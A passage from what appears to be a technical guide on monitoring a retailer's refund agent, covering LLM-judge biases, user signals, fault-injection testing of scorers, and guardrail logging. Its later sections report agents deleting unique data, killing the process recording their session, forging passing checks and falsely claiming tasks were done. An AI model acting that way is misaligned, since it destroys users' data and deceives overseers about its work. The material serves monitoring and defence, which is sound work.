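Running the same judge several times and taking the majority vote adds little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. The runs mostly made the same mistakes. Panels of different models gained less than independent votes would have, though Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

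The retailer could also use a *typed decision model*, which returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Langfuse and LangChain both support these models as judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of them with LLM judges on choosing the better of two answers. The typed models were about as accurate as the LLM judges on unaltered answers, and the typical 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much. At the typed models' price, a deployer could score all its traffic. But a reviewer who opens a failing trace would see only a number, with no explanation of why it failed.

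### Leniency, length and tone

Leniency is the most damaging error for a monitor because it hides failures. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that most judge models of the time leaned towards "correct" when unsure. Newer models still have the problem. All 26 that Hong and colleagues tested recognised good replies better than bad ones. The most accurate overall, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good replies and 61.5% of the bad ones, while DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the good replies and 11.6% of the bad ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessing feedback on students' incorrect programs accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

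Many of the bad replies in Hong's set were long-winded or insensitive rather than false, and a judge may be better at catching a misquoted deadline. Still, the results are a reason to distrust overall agreement as a measure. Langfuse cites 80–90% agreement between strong judges and people. But if 99% of the refund agent's replies are sound, a judge that passes every reply will agree with a careful reviewer 99% of the time without catching any of the bad ones.

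Judges also respond to length, but in different directions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose a reply was had a correlation of 0.87 with its raw length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper from the 2024 one, found that most of its judges preferred longer replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 LLM judges marked down padding, which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

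Emotional wording still affects current judges. Lukassen and colleagues had each judge choose between a clearer and a less clear answer to the same question. The five 2026 judges chose correctly 94–98% of the time, but their average accuracy fell to 77–84% when one of the answers had padding or an emotional tone. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, so adding such an instruction to a rubric doesn't reliably fix the problem. Some of the rewrites may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional, in which case the judges were partly right to react. The older bias towards an answer because of its position had almost disappeared in these judges, and it doesn't arise when a judge scores one reply at a time.

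All of Lukassen's tests compared pairs of answers, so the size of the effect on single replies is uncertain. But if the retailer rewrites its instructions to make the agent warmer and briefer, the share of `unsupported` verdicts might change even though the agent's promises are just as accurate. The retailer can test for this by having someone reword a few dozen stored replies without changing their facts, and judging both versions.

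### Signals from users

Users know things a judge does not, such as whether the answer solved their problem, but few report them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant rated 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% of users. Hong and colleagues found 65 clicks on the dislike button in a sample of 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%. At that rate, the refund agent's 1,000,000 monthly conversations would produce about 1,600 dislikes. The users who click may also differ from those who don't.

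Implicit signals are far more common. The same 40,000 sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 complaints. Hong and colleagues found repeats and rephrasings by measuring how closely a message resembled the previous one, and complaints by searching for set phrases. They then used a language model to check the matches. They also flagged users who replied too quickly to have read the answer. These signals are hard to interpret, since a customer may repeat a question because the agent misunderstood it or because the first answer was unwelcome.

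Nam and colleagues also had a language model rate the sentiment of each developer's follow-up message. About 8% of turns carried a positive or negative signal, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their final labels agreed with the model's 75% of the time, and 85% of the time for messages the model had rated negative. This shows the method can recognise annoyance, but annoyance is only loosely related to failure, since a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. Developers whose messages were more negative were less likely to return in later weeks, but the correlation was weak (0.15).

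When users object in words, the objection often contains information that automated scoring lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort negative feedback from real chat logs to filter out personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan, and it classed 48% as applying to anyone who asked the same question. A model given the generally applicable feedback fixed the problem in 89% of cases, against 70% without it. But when only the reply written with the feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger judge model preferred that reply just 34% of the time, or 54% when a smaller model wrote the replies. These percentages are rough, because another automated judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations. They still suggest caution about the mixed results that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reported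 from using such feedback to improve models, since some of the apparent noise may come from the judges.

Abandoned conversations are harder to interpret because satisfied customers also leave, but the timing helps. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to put things right. A request for a human is more explicit, but some customers ask for one before the agent has done anything, and the refund agent is supposed to pass ineligible cases to staff. The retailer would learn more by counting requests made after the agent has given a decision.

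No user signal reliably reveals mistakes in the customer's favour. A customer who gets a full refund when a restocking fee was due has no reason to complain and may click thumbs-up, while one correctly refused a late return may click thumbs-down. User signals are therefore most useful for choosing which conversations a judge or a person should read, while code checks are used to find overpayments.

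### How a set-up goes wrong

If the rubric has no category for a failure, conversations with that failure pass, as with the ordering agent in *Catching One in Five* (2026). The scores look good, but the problem appears in complaints about conversations that passed. It may also appear in the judge's written reasons, which can describe a fault even when the judge passes the conversation because no label fits.

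*Someone changes the judge.* In Langfuse, changing a project's default model switches every evaluator that uses it. Many scores then jump on the same day without a new release of the agent. The new judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues found no reliable improvement between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model when they used them as judges. Edits to a rubric have the same effect, since Langfuse immediately applies the latest version to live traffic. A feature in LangChain's tools that adds people's corrections to the judge's prompt as examples can also shift scores, because the prompt changes as corrections accumulate. Before any such change, the retailer can score a few hundred stored traces with the old and new judges and record the difference.

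*The judge doesn't receive the evidence.* If a software update stops copying tool results onto the top span, a strict judge will mark nearly every reply unsupported, and a lenient one will pass them. With the rubric above, the judge should instead return `cannot_tell` much more often, and its own trace will show the empty field.

*The judge stops running.* The average score may not change, so the problem shows only in the number of scores. Langfuse, for example, scheduled its older evaluators, which score whole traces, to stop producing results on its cloud service after 16 November 2026. LangChain pauses an evaluator that reaches its weekly spending limit and restarts it on Monday, so a retailer could have no scores for weekends. Rate limits can leave similar gaps at busy times, because Langfuse gives up on an assessment after several failed retries.

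*Software misreads the verdict.* In an experiment by Yang and colleagues where judges debated two answers, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. The researchers had not logged these cases, so they could not tell how much of the result came from this error. If the retailer's own code counts unreadable verdicts as passes, the measured failure rate will fall when a judge starts wrapping its verdict in extra text. Storing the raw output and counting unreadable verdicts separately makes the problem visible.

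## Testing the scorers on known failures

If 98% of the refund agent's sampled conversations pass, either the agent is reliable or the judge misses most faults. Live traffic can't show which, because nobody knows the right verdict on most of it. The retailer can find out by running the judge on conversations with known faults.

Complaints supply a few failures to test on, but miss any that nobody reported. *Fault injection* can supply more. Someone copies a run known to be correct and adds one fault to the copy, for example by deleting the eligibility check. The scorer then judges the copy and the original separately. Software engineers have similarly planted bugs in programs for half a century to check whether their tests catch them.

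### Why recall alone misleads

Suppose the retailer makes 100 pairs and the judge flags 60 of the faulty copies. Its recall is 60%. If it also flags 55 of the clean originals, most of those 60 flags probably have nothing to do with the faults. *Paired discrimination*, written Δ, corrects for this:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Here Δ is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, out of a maximum of 1. A scorer that flags everything or nothing gets 0, and one that flags at random gets 0 on average.

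Subtracting the scorer's overall false-alarm rate from its recall can be misleading. Suppose a judge tends to flag replies that mention a restocking fee. If most of the planted faults are in restocking-fee cases, recall will be high even if the judge never detects a fault. The overall false-alarm rate will be much lower, because most clean runs involve no fee. Comparing each faulty copy with its own original removes this effect.

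If the copy and the original look the same to the scorer, the expected Δ is zero, though recall can still look respectable.

### The refund-desk experiment

Mohammadi tested five scorers this way on the simulated refund desk. The clean runs came from a script that follows the procedure in six situations: a full refund, a refund less a restocking fee, and four kinds of case that the agent must pass to a person. To make each faulty run, a program changed one step of a clean run and replayed the tool calls on a fresh copy of the desk, so the tool results after the fault were genuine. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types.

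The judges were Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, both small open models running on one workstation. The fifth scorer was a set of eight rules written in code.

| Scorer | Recall | False alarms in 100 clean runs | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33 | +0.16 |
| Qwen 14B, sees every step and must check each one | 86% | 0 | +0.83 |
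| The same, majority of three votes | 84% | 1 | +0.81 |
| Llama 8B, sees every step and must check each one | 99% | 100 | −0.01 |
| Eight rules in code | 67% | 0 | +0.60 |

Llama has the highest recall in the table but is useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The 28-point gap between the reply-only judge's recall and its false-alarm rate overstates how well it detects faults. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in three of the escalation situations, and many of the planted faults were in the refunds it tended to flag even when they were clean.

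The results by fault type show where each scorer's recall came from.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: Δ | Rules: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | +1.00 | 0% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | +1.00 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | +1.00 | 100% |
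| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | +1.00 | 100% |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | +0.96 | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | +0.18 | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged three-quarters of the refunds made without an eligibility check, but it flagged their clean originals just as often. In October Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the first four fault types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero. The judge had never been able to find these faults, but a retailer tracking only recall would have thought it had become worse at finding them.

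The two Qwen judges were given different instructions as well as different information, so the October tests also measured the effect of each separately. A judge given every step but told to assess only the reply scored +0.69 on the first four fault types, compared with +1.00 when told to check each step. A judge told to check each step but not given the steps scored about zero. The steps were therefore necessary, and the instruction to check them raised the score further.

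The invented promises are the most worrying result for a business. In each of these runs, one of four invented sentences was added to an otherwise correct reply. The step-checking judge caught the sentence about an apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run the reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

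A separate judge that only compares the reply with the records, like the one for unsupported claims described earlier, might do better, but Mohammadi did not test one. Code can catch some unsupported claims. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a check that extracts every identifier, file path and number from an agent's final answer and confirms that each appears in some tool result. For the refund agent, this would catch an invented €10 voucher if no tool had returned the number 10. It would miss the claim about the cancelled subscription, which contains no number or identifier.

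Code checks also need testing on real runs. The original eight rules missed the wrong-tool fault, so Mohammadi later wrote a ninth that required the steps in the script's exact order. It caught all 50 instances of the fault without flagging any clean run. But when a language model ran the desk instead of the script, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 conversations that the other rules had passed. In most of these, the model had escalated the case more than once, which the script never does.

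### Unsafe actions in medical records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used the same method on agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital records system. Most of the tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 written by physicians. Ghafouri collected 193 clean runs, 137 by AI agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 faulty copies covering eight types of fault. The faults included ordering for the wrong patient, multiplying a dose by ten, deleting a required laboratory check and misreporting a value. Six open-weight judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters scored every run.

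The experiment varied how much evidence the judges received. These are the averages when the judges had to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ when the final answer stays the same | Δ when it changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| Also the results those calls returned | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
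| Also the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

The second row, where judges flag 39% of correct runs, applies to a deployer that stores tool calls without their results. Changing the instructions had a much smaller effect, at most 0.10. Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 0.18. Reasoning may still be useful to a monitor, because these faults were edited into the runs afterwards, so the agent had no motive that its reasoning could reveal.

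Misreported values were the hardest fault to detect even with full evidence, as invented promises were at the refund desk. A majority of the judges flagged only 35% of them. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts in which a judge wrongly called a run safe, and in nine the judge had written that the value contradicted the record. In some misses, then, the judge noticed the error but didn't treat it as disqualifying, which a stricter rubric might fix.

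Specialist training did not help either. MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

Combining different kinds of scorer worked best. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the faults, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The judges caught every wrong medical code, which the checker had no rule for, and the checker caught every skipped laboratory check and most of the misreported values. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% overall but passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. The clean runs are weak evidence of the checker's false-alarm rate, because Ghafouri had used the checker to choose them. Of 587 ordinary agent runs that the grader had accepted, the checker flagged 9, all because the agent decided against an order without retrieving the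 necessary laboratory result.

### Faults in the surrounding system

Some failures start in the tools and connections around the model. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 traces recorded with Langfuse to test diagnosis of such faults. The researchers ran five multi-agent applications on five inputs. They ran each input once normally and once with each of ten faults, such as a failed tool, a 15-second delay, a corrupted result or a guardrail that lets through a request it should block. Five language models then had to name the fault from the trace alone.

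The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for guessing. Every model included a failed tool among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 traces, because the trace contains an explicit error. No model included a bypassed guardrail in its top three more than once in 25 traces. The trace shows the guardrail approving a request, and you have to know the policy to tell that the approval was wrong.

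Naming one fault out of ten is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these scores understate how useful the models might be as alarms. Code is also better suited to some of the faults, since it can easily count three identical tool calls or time a delay, but Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based comparison to future work. They found that summarising each step of long traces on one line cut the cost of running DeepSeek on the whole set from $16.45 to $1.91, with similar accuracy. Adding a normal run of the same input for comparison helped the 14B model spot oversized outputs and slow tools, but it didn't help any model find the bypassed guardrail.

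A tool can also report success when it has done nothing. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, planted this fault and three others in simulated retail and airline agents. In the airline case, the tool confirms a change to a booking without making it. The trace contains evidence of the fault only if the agent reads the booking again. If it doesn't, a judge can reasonably pass the run on the evidence available, so the deployer needs to check the database instead. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but in 27 of these the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used that information.

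### Mistakes that nobody planted

Real mistakes can be harder to spot than planted ones. Mohammadi had Qwen 14B act as a refund agent in 60 conversations, and it failed in 13, each time by stopping too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13 failures, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The planted failures end with a message promising to look into the matter. In the seven real failures that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written what read like a finished answer. The gap in detection is large, although there were only 13 real failures and the same model was both agent and judge.

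*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this problem on a larger scale, using 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service agents from eight model families. The agents falsely told the customer that the job was done in 45% of failed airline cases, 47% of failed retail cases and 3% of failed telecom cases. The simulated customer in the telecom cases could also check the state of the system, which may explain the lower rate.

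Five judge models were poor at telling these false successes from real ones. *AUROC* is the chance that a scorer ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on labelled runs, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the same benchmark. A retailer with a few hundred confirmed false successes could still try such a classifier cheaply.

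*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also studies naturally occurring mistakes, but in longer work. The team analysed 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. From these they built TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Six frontier models then had to find it. The best score was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, which averaged around 30 steps. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 49% of the failed software runs. On the science runs, which averaged about ten steps, it found the exact step 63% of the time.

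Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but the judges raised many false alarms. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and run counts.

| Judge | Software: recall | Software: false alarms | Computer use: recall | Computer use: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
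| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

Rahman and colleagues summarise detection with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The best results were 69.9% on software and 88.2% on computer use. But failed runs made up half of the software set and three-quarters of the computer-use set, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored about 67.5% and 85.7%, only slightly less. This is a good reason to ask for false-alarm rates whenever a vendor quotes F1.

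Newer models may do somewhat better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could name the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs from multi-agent systems. GPT-5.5 found it 45% of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% over repeated tests. The paper also tested detectors that use only the shape of a run, such as its length and how its steps depend on each other. On coding runs the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.85, partly because failed runs there are shorter. On simulated customer-service runs none exceeded 0.67, so the retailer is unlikely to learn much from the length of a conversation.

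How the judge reads a trace may matter as much as which model it is. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 reading a whole trace at once with the same model inside a system that assesses each span separately. On software traces, people had marked 7% of the spans flagged in the first set-up as errors, compared with 86% in the second. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and the measure does not count missed errors. The gap is still wide enough for a deployer with long traces to try both.

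Training can help too. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on runs with every step labelled. For failed runs, most of the training reward was Scout's accuracy on correct steps multiplied by its accuracy on incorrect ones, so flagging every step or none earned nothing from that part. They report that Scout locates mistakes better than the frontier judges. Using it to choose the best of several attempts raised success on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the choosing. Scout needed 1,904 runs with step-by-step labels, and few deployers have that many.

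### Damage in runs that count as solved

A test of the final result can also pass a run that did harm along the way. In one TRAVERSE run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built correctly, so the benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and that run also counted as solved.

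Rahman and colleagues searched all the runs for unsafe actions with keywords and LLM judges. One judge identified 65, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. Such runs were rare, but more than half of the 65 actions were in steps that human annotators had marked as correct, because the annotators were looking for mistakes that hurt the task. A keyword search alone would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

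Some agents also faked their results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test to catch the faking. In one solved run, the agent had made up a result instead of computing it. The paper gives no count of these cases, so they show that fabrication happens but not how often.

For the retailer, the equivalent would be an agent that issues the right refund and also cancels the customer's other orders. A judge that only checks whether the refund was correct would pass it. Code can list every action that changes a record and flag any that the request didn't require.

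### What carries over to business traffic

Any judge, in any business, will score zero on faults it can't see. The other results depend on the test. A planted fault is usually a single error in an otherwise perfect run, while real failures often cascade. In TRAVERSE, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

Planting a fault can also create a side effect that reveals it. Zhao and colleagues planted faults by removing or redirecting links between steps, and a program that looked only for a side effect of the edit could identify every fault. They therefore did not count those tests as evidence about detectors.

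Overall recall depends heavily on the mix of failures. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 18% of the invented promises and all of the skipped eligibility checks. If nine in ten of the retailer's real failures were invented promises and the rest were skipped checks, the judge's recall would be 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 26%, compared with 86% in the experiment.

The refund-desk and clinical judges were small or mid-sized open models, and a current frontier model would probably catch more failures on the same runs. The TRAVERSE judges were much larger and still performed poorly, but their tasks were several times as long as a typical refund. Neither result predicts how well a frontier judge would do on the retailer's six-step conversations, so the retailer has to measure it.

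### Testing a scorer on your own traces

A retailer could run its own test in about a week, using the refund judge and a few hundred stored conversations.

1. Choose about 200 real conversations and have someone confirm from the order and payment records that each was handled correctly. Include refusals and escalations as well as refunds. Use real conversations instead of scripted ones, because a check that fits a script may flag harmless variation.

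2. List the failures that would cost the most, starting with past complaints and the written procedure. For the refund agent, these might be a skipped eligibility check, a false purchase date, a wrong amount, an invented promise and a false claim that a refund has gone through.

3. Make at least 50 faulty copies for each failure, with one fault in each. Keep the rest consistent, so that a reply states the amount the agent actually refunded. If a fault would change later tool results, replay the calls in a test system, never in the live one, where the refund tool would pay. Write many different invented promises, since four sentences gave Mohammadi a result that depended mostly on one of them.

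4. Make some harmless edits too, such as reordering fields or writing $80 as $80.00. Ghafouri used 60 of these to confirm that the judges were reacting to the faults and not to the editing.

5. For each fault, check whether the evidence reaches the judge. If the copy and the original look identical in the judge's own trace, changing the prompt won't help. The judge needs more of the record.

6. Run the scorer exactly as it runs on live traffic, with the same shortening of long inputs and the same code for reading verdicts. Mix the copies and originals together and score each one separately.

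7. Calculate recall, the flag rate on the originals and Δ for each failure separately. If the scorer flags only the faulty copy in *b* pairs and only the original in *c* pairs, out of *n*, then Δ = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. With 50 pairs, *b* = 30 and *c* = 2, Δ is 0.56 and the 95% range is roughly 0.40 to 0.72. This assumes that each pair comes from a different conversation.

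8. Score more clean conversations if the false-alarm rate matters, as it does when real failures are rare. No false alarms in 100 clean runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. With 1,000 runs, the limit falls to about 0.4%.

9. Score every confirmed real failure the business has, and keep these separate from the planted ones. If the judge catches 90% of planted false claims and 40% of real ones, the planted ones are too easy. Rewrite them to resemble the real cases.

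10. Add code checks for whatever the judge misses, then measure the combination, including its false alarms. Keep the whole set and run it again whenever the judge's model, prompt, input or serving software changes.

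## Using guardrail triggers as a warning signal

Unlike an LLM judge, a guardrail runs while the request is still in progress. Most products can log each time it fires, so a deployer can get a daily count of triggers with little extra work. That count depends at least as much on what customers write and how often the guardrail is wrong as on how well the model behaves.

### Where the checks sit and what they log

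Microsoft's Foundry platform can check an agent at four points: the user's message, the tool call the agent proposes, the result the tool returns and the final reply. The table shows where the common types of guardrail would run in the refund agent.

| Guardrail | What it reads | What makes it fire |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content classifier | Customer's message, reply | Hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm above a chosen severity |
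| Personal-data filter | Customer's message, reply | A card number, name or address |
| Injection detector | Customer's message, tool results | Text that tries to override the agent's instructions, including text hidden in a document |
| Grounding check | Reply, with its sources | A statement that the sources do not support |
| Tool-call rule | Proposed call or its result | A refund over a limit, or one without an eligibility check |

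The grounding check is the closest match to the retailer's problem with invented promises. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that compares the reply with the source text and the customer's question, then scores it for support and relevance. If both thresholds are set to 0.7, the check blocks any reply that scores lower on either measure. The default version does not support conversational uses. It gives lower scores to reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so a polite apology could push a correct reply below the threshold. A newer version handles conversation, but if staff update the guardrail and leave out the version setting, the service returns to the default. Triggers could then rise suddenly even though the agent has not changed.

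Some checks log no triggers because they never run. Foundry lets a deployer add a grounding check to a guardrail and assign that guardrail to an agent, but the check takes effect only for plain models. The agent could invent a promise in every reply without triggering the check.

The names of the settings are also misleading. At "High", Amazon's content filter blocks content even when it has low confidence that the content is harmful, while Microsoft Foundry's filter flags only the most severe content. Yet Microsoft's table labels that setting the most restrictive.

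AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows that when Amazon's filter fires, it returns the category, its confidence, the strength setting and the action taken. Foundry returns separate "detected" and "filtered" fields, which distinguish a detection from a block. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, logs its checks only if the deployer turns logging on. According to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*, the entries then include the prompt, the reply and the verdicts, and the deployer can attach an identifier that links each entry to the rest of the request.

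AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* also lists a count of guardrail interventions, which staff can split by type of check, by input or output, and by guardrail version. None of the listed metrics counts false alarms or misses, because the service has no correct verdicts to compare its decisions with.

### What a trigger count measures

Suppose *A* of *N* conversations contain what a guardrail looks for. With recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the expected count is

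triggers = *rA* + *f*(*N* − *A*).

The count excludes the (1 − *r*)*A* cases that the guardrail missed. Because the log records only the total, many combinations of real attempts and false alarms could produce the same count.

The number of guardrail triggers can double because users' behavior changed. In October, 2,000 of the refund agent's 1,000,000 conversations contain an attempt to trick it into paying. The injection detector catches 80% of these, or 1,600, and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other 998,000, or about 2,000, for a total of roughly 3,600 triggers. In November, a post about a supposed free-refund trick spreads online, and attempts rise to 6,500. The detector catches 5,200 of them and still raises about 2,000 false alarms. The total doubles to roughly 7,200, although the agent resists these attempts exactly as well as it did in October.

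The same doubling could come from harmless traffic. If attempts had stayed at 2,000 but customers had begun pasting in error messages that raised the detector's false-alarm rate to 0.56%, there would also have been about 7,200 triggers. Longer conversations can have a similar effect on a grounding check. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, found that Amazon's grounding scores became less reliable as conversations got longer, which added noise to its monitoring.

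The number of guardrail triggers can stay flat while the model gets worse. Suppose a personal-data filter flags 2% of harmless replies, mostly because the agent is confirming a customer's own address, and this produces about 20,000 triggers a month. A model update then raises the number of replies that reveal someone else's address from 50 to 200. If the filter catches 90% of these, the count rises by about 130, which is less than the ordinary random variation in a count of that size. The update also raises the number of invented promises from 10,000 to 30,000, but this adds no triggers because the filter only checks for personal data.

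AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* mostly encourages AWS customers to read a rising trigger count as a sign of a change in users. For example, if attempts to retrieve sensitive information keep increasing, someone may be trying to get unauthorised data. This is the right explanation to consider first for checks on a customer's first message to the retailer's agent, because replacing the model would not change the count. Later messages depend partly on the agent, since a bad answer can provoke an abusive reply.

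Output triggers are more informative about the model than input triggers. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* turned off input filtering on three cloud platforms and sent 123 malicious prompts to each. The output filters blocked two responses on one platform, one on another and none on the third. In many cases the model had already refused, so the filter had nothing to block. A sudden rise in output triggers while traffic is steady is therefore worth investigating. The absence of a rise is weaker evidence, because the filters also missed some harmful responses.

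A count of zero may also mean that the guardrail cannot read the material. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two text-only guards that blocked none of 300 inputs sent through a non-text channel, though 100 were harmful. The same guards separated harmful from harmless inputs well in ordinary text. Sending a few harmful test messages through each channel every week would reveal a guardrail that has stopped working.

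### Shadow mode and blocking mode

In *shadow mode*, a guardrail logs its verdict and lets the request continue. Amazon announced this as detect mode in April 2025, and Google offers an "inspect only" setting. Foundry offers the equivalent for models but not for agents, whose guardrails must block whatever they flag.

Shadow mode shows what would have happened without the guardrail. Suppose the 1,600 attempts that the detector flagged in October go through to the refund agent, which wrongly pays 16 of them. In a later month, after a model update, it wrongly pays 160 of another 1,600. The trigger count is the same in both months, but in shadow mode the payment records show that the agent was tricked ten times as often after the update.

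In blocking mode, the retailer records 1,600 blocked attempts in each month and no wrongful refunds from them. The model never received the messages, so it produced no responses to them. The retailer also loses evidence about false alarms, because it can't see when a blocked customer would have received an ordinary, correct refund. Blocking can inflate the count, since a customer whose harmless message is blocked may reword it twice and trigger the guardrail each time.

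Shadow mode lets harmful behavior through. It suits new rules and low-stakes ones, and Redpanda, a data-platform vendor, advises customers to test a policy change this way and review the results in the traces before blocking anything. A retailer could not reasonably use shadow mode for a filter that stops the agent from revealing card numbers. Instead, the retailer can store the blocked requests and replay them later against the current model in a test system where the refund tool issues no real refunds. Replay shows the model's first response, but not what the customer would have written next.

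AWS also suggests using detect mode to look for false negatives. To find them, someone has to score a sample of the traffic that the guardrail passed, because a missed attack looks the same as a harmless message in the log in either mode.

### How often guardrails are wrong

Vendors publish little about false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed six published defences against injected instructions and found a usable false-alarm rate for only three, each measured under different conditions. *SITO* (2026), a commissioned assessment of a commercial text-safety service, notes that the vendor's documentation describes the false-alarm rate on harmless text as unquantified.

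*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to business deployments. It collects 68 documented failures of real chatbots, pairs each conversation with a corrected version, and runs both sets through ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models prompted to act as moderators. The table shows selected results.

| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
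|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shield | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

These percentages come from the published counts, because the paper's column of false-positive rates gives the share of flags that were wrong. Detection was also scored leniently. For systems that read one message at a time, a flag on the user's message counted as catching the failure, but in the corrected versions only flags on the chatbot's messages counted as errors. GPT-4o did much better than the dedicated products, but its prompt listed the failure categories the researchers had used to label the incidents. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter can't recognise without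 a reliable source to compare it with.

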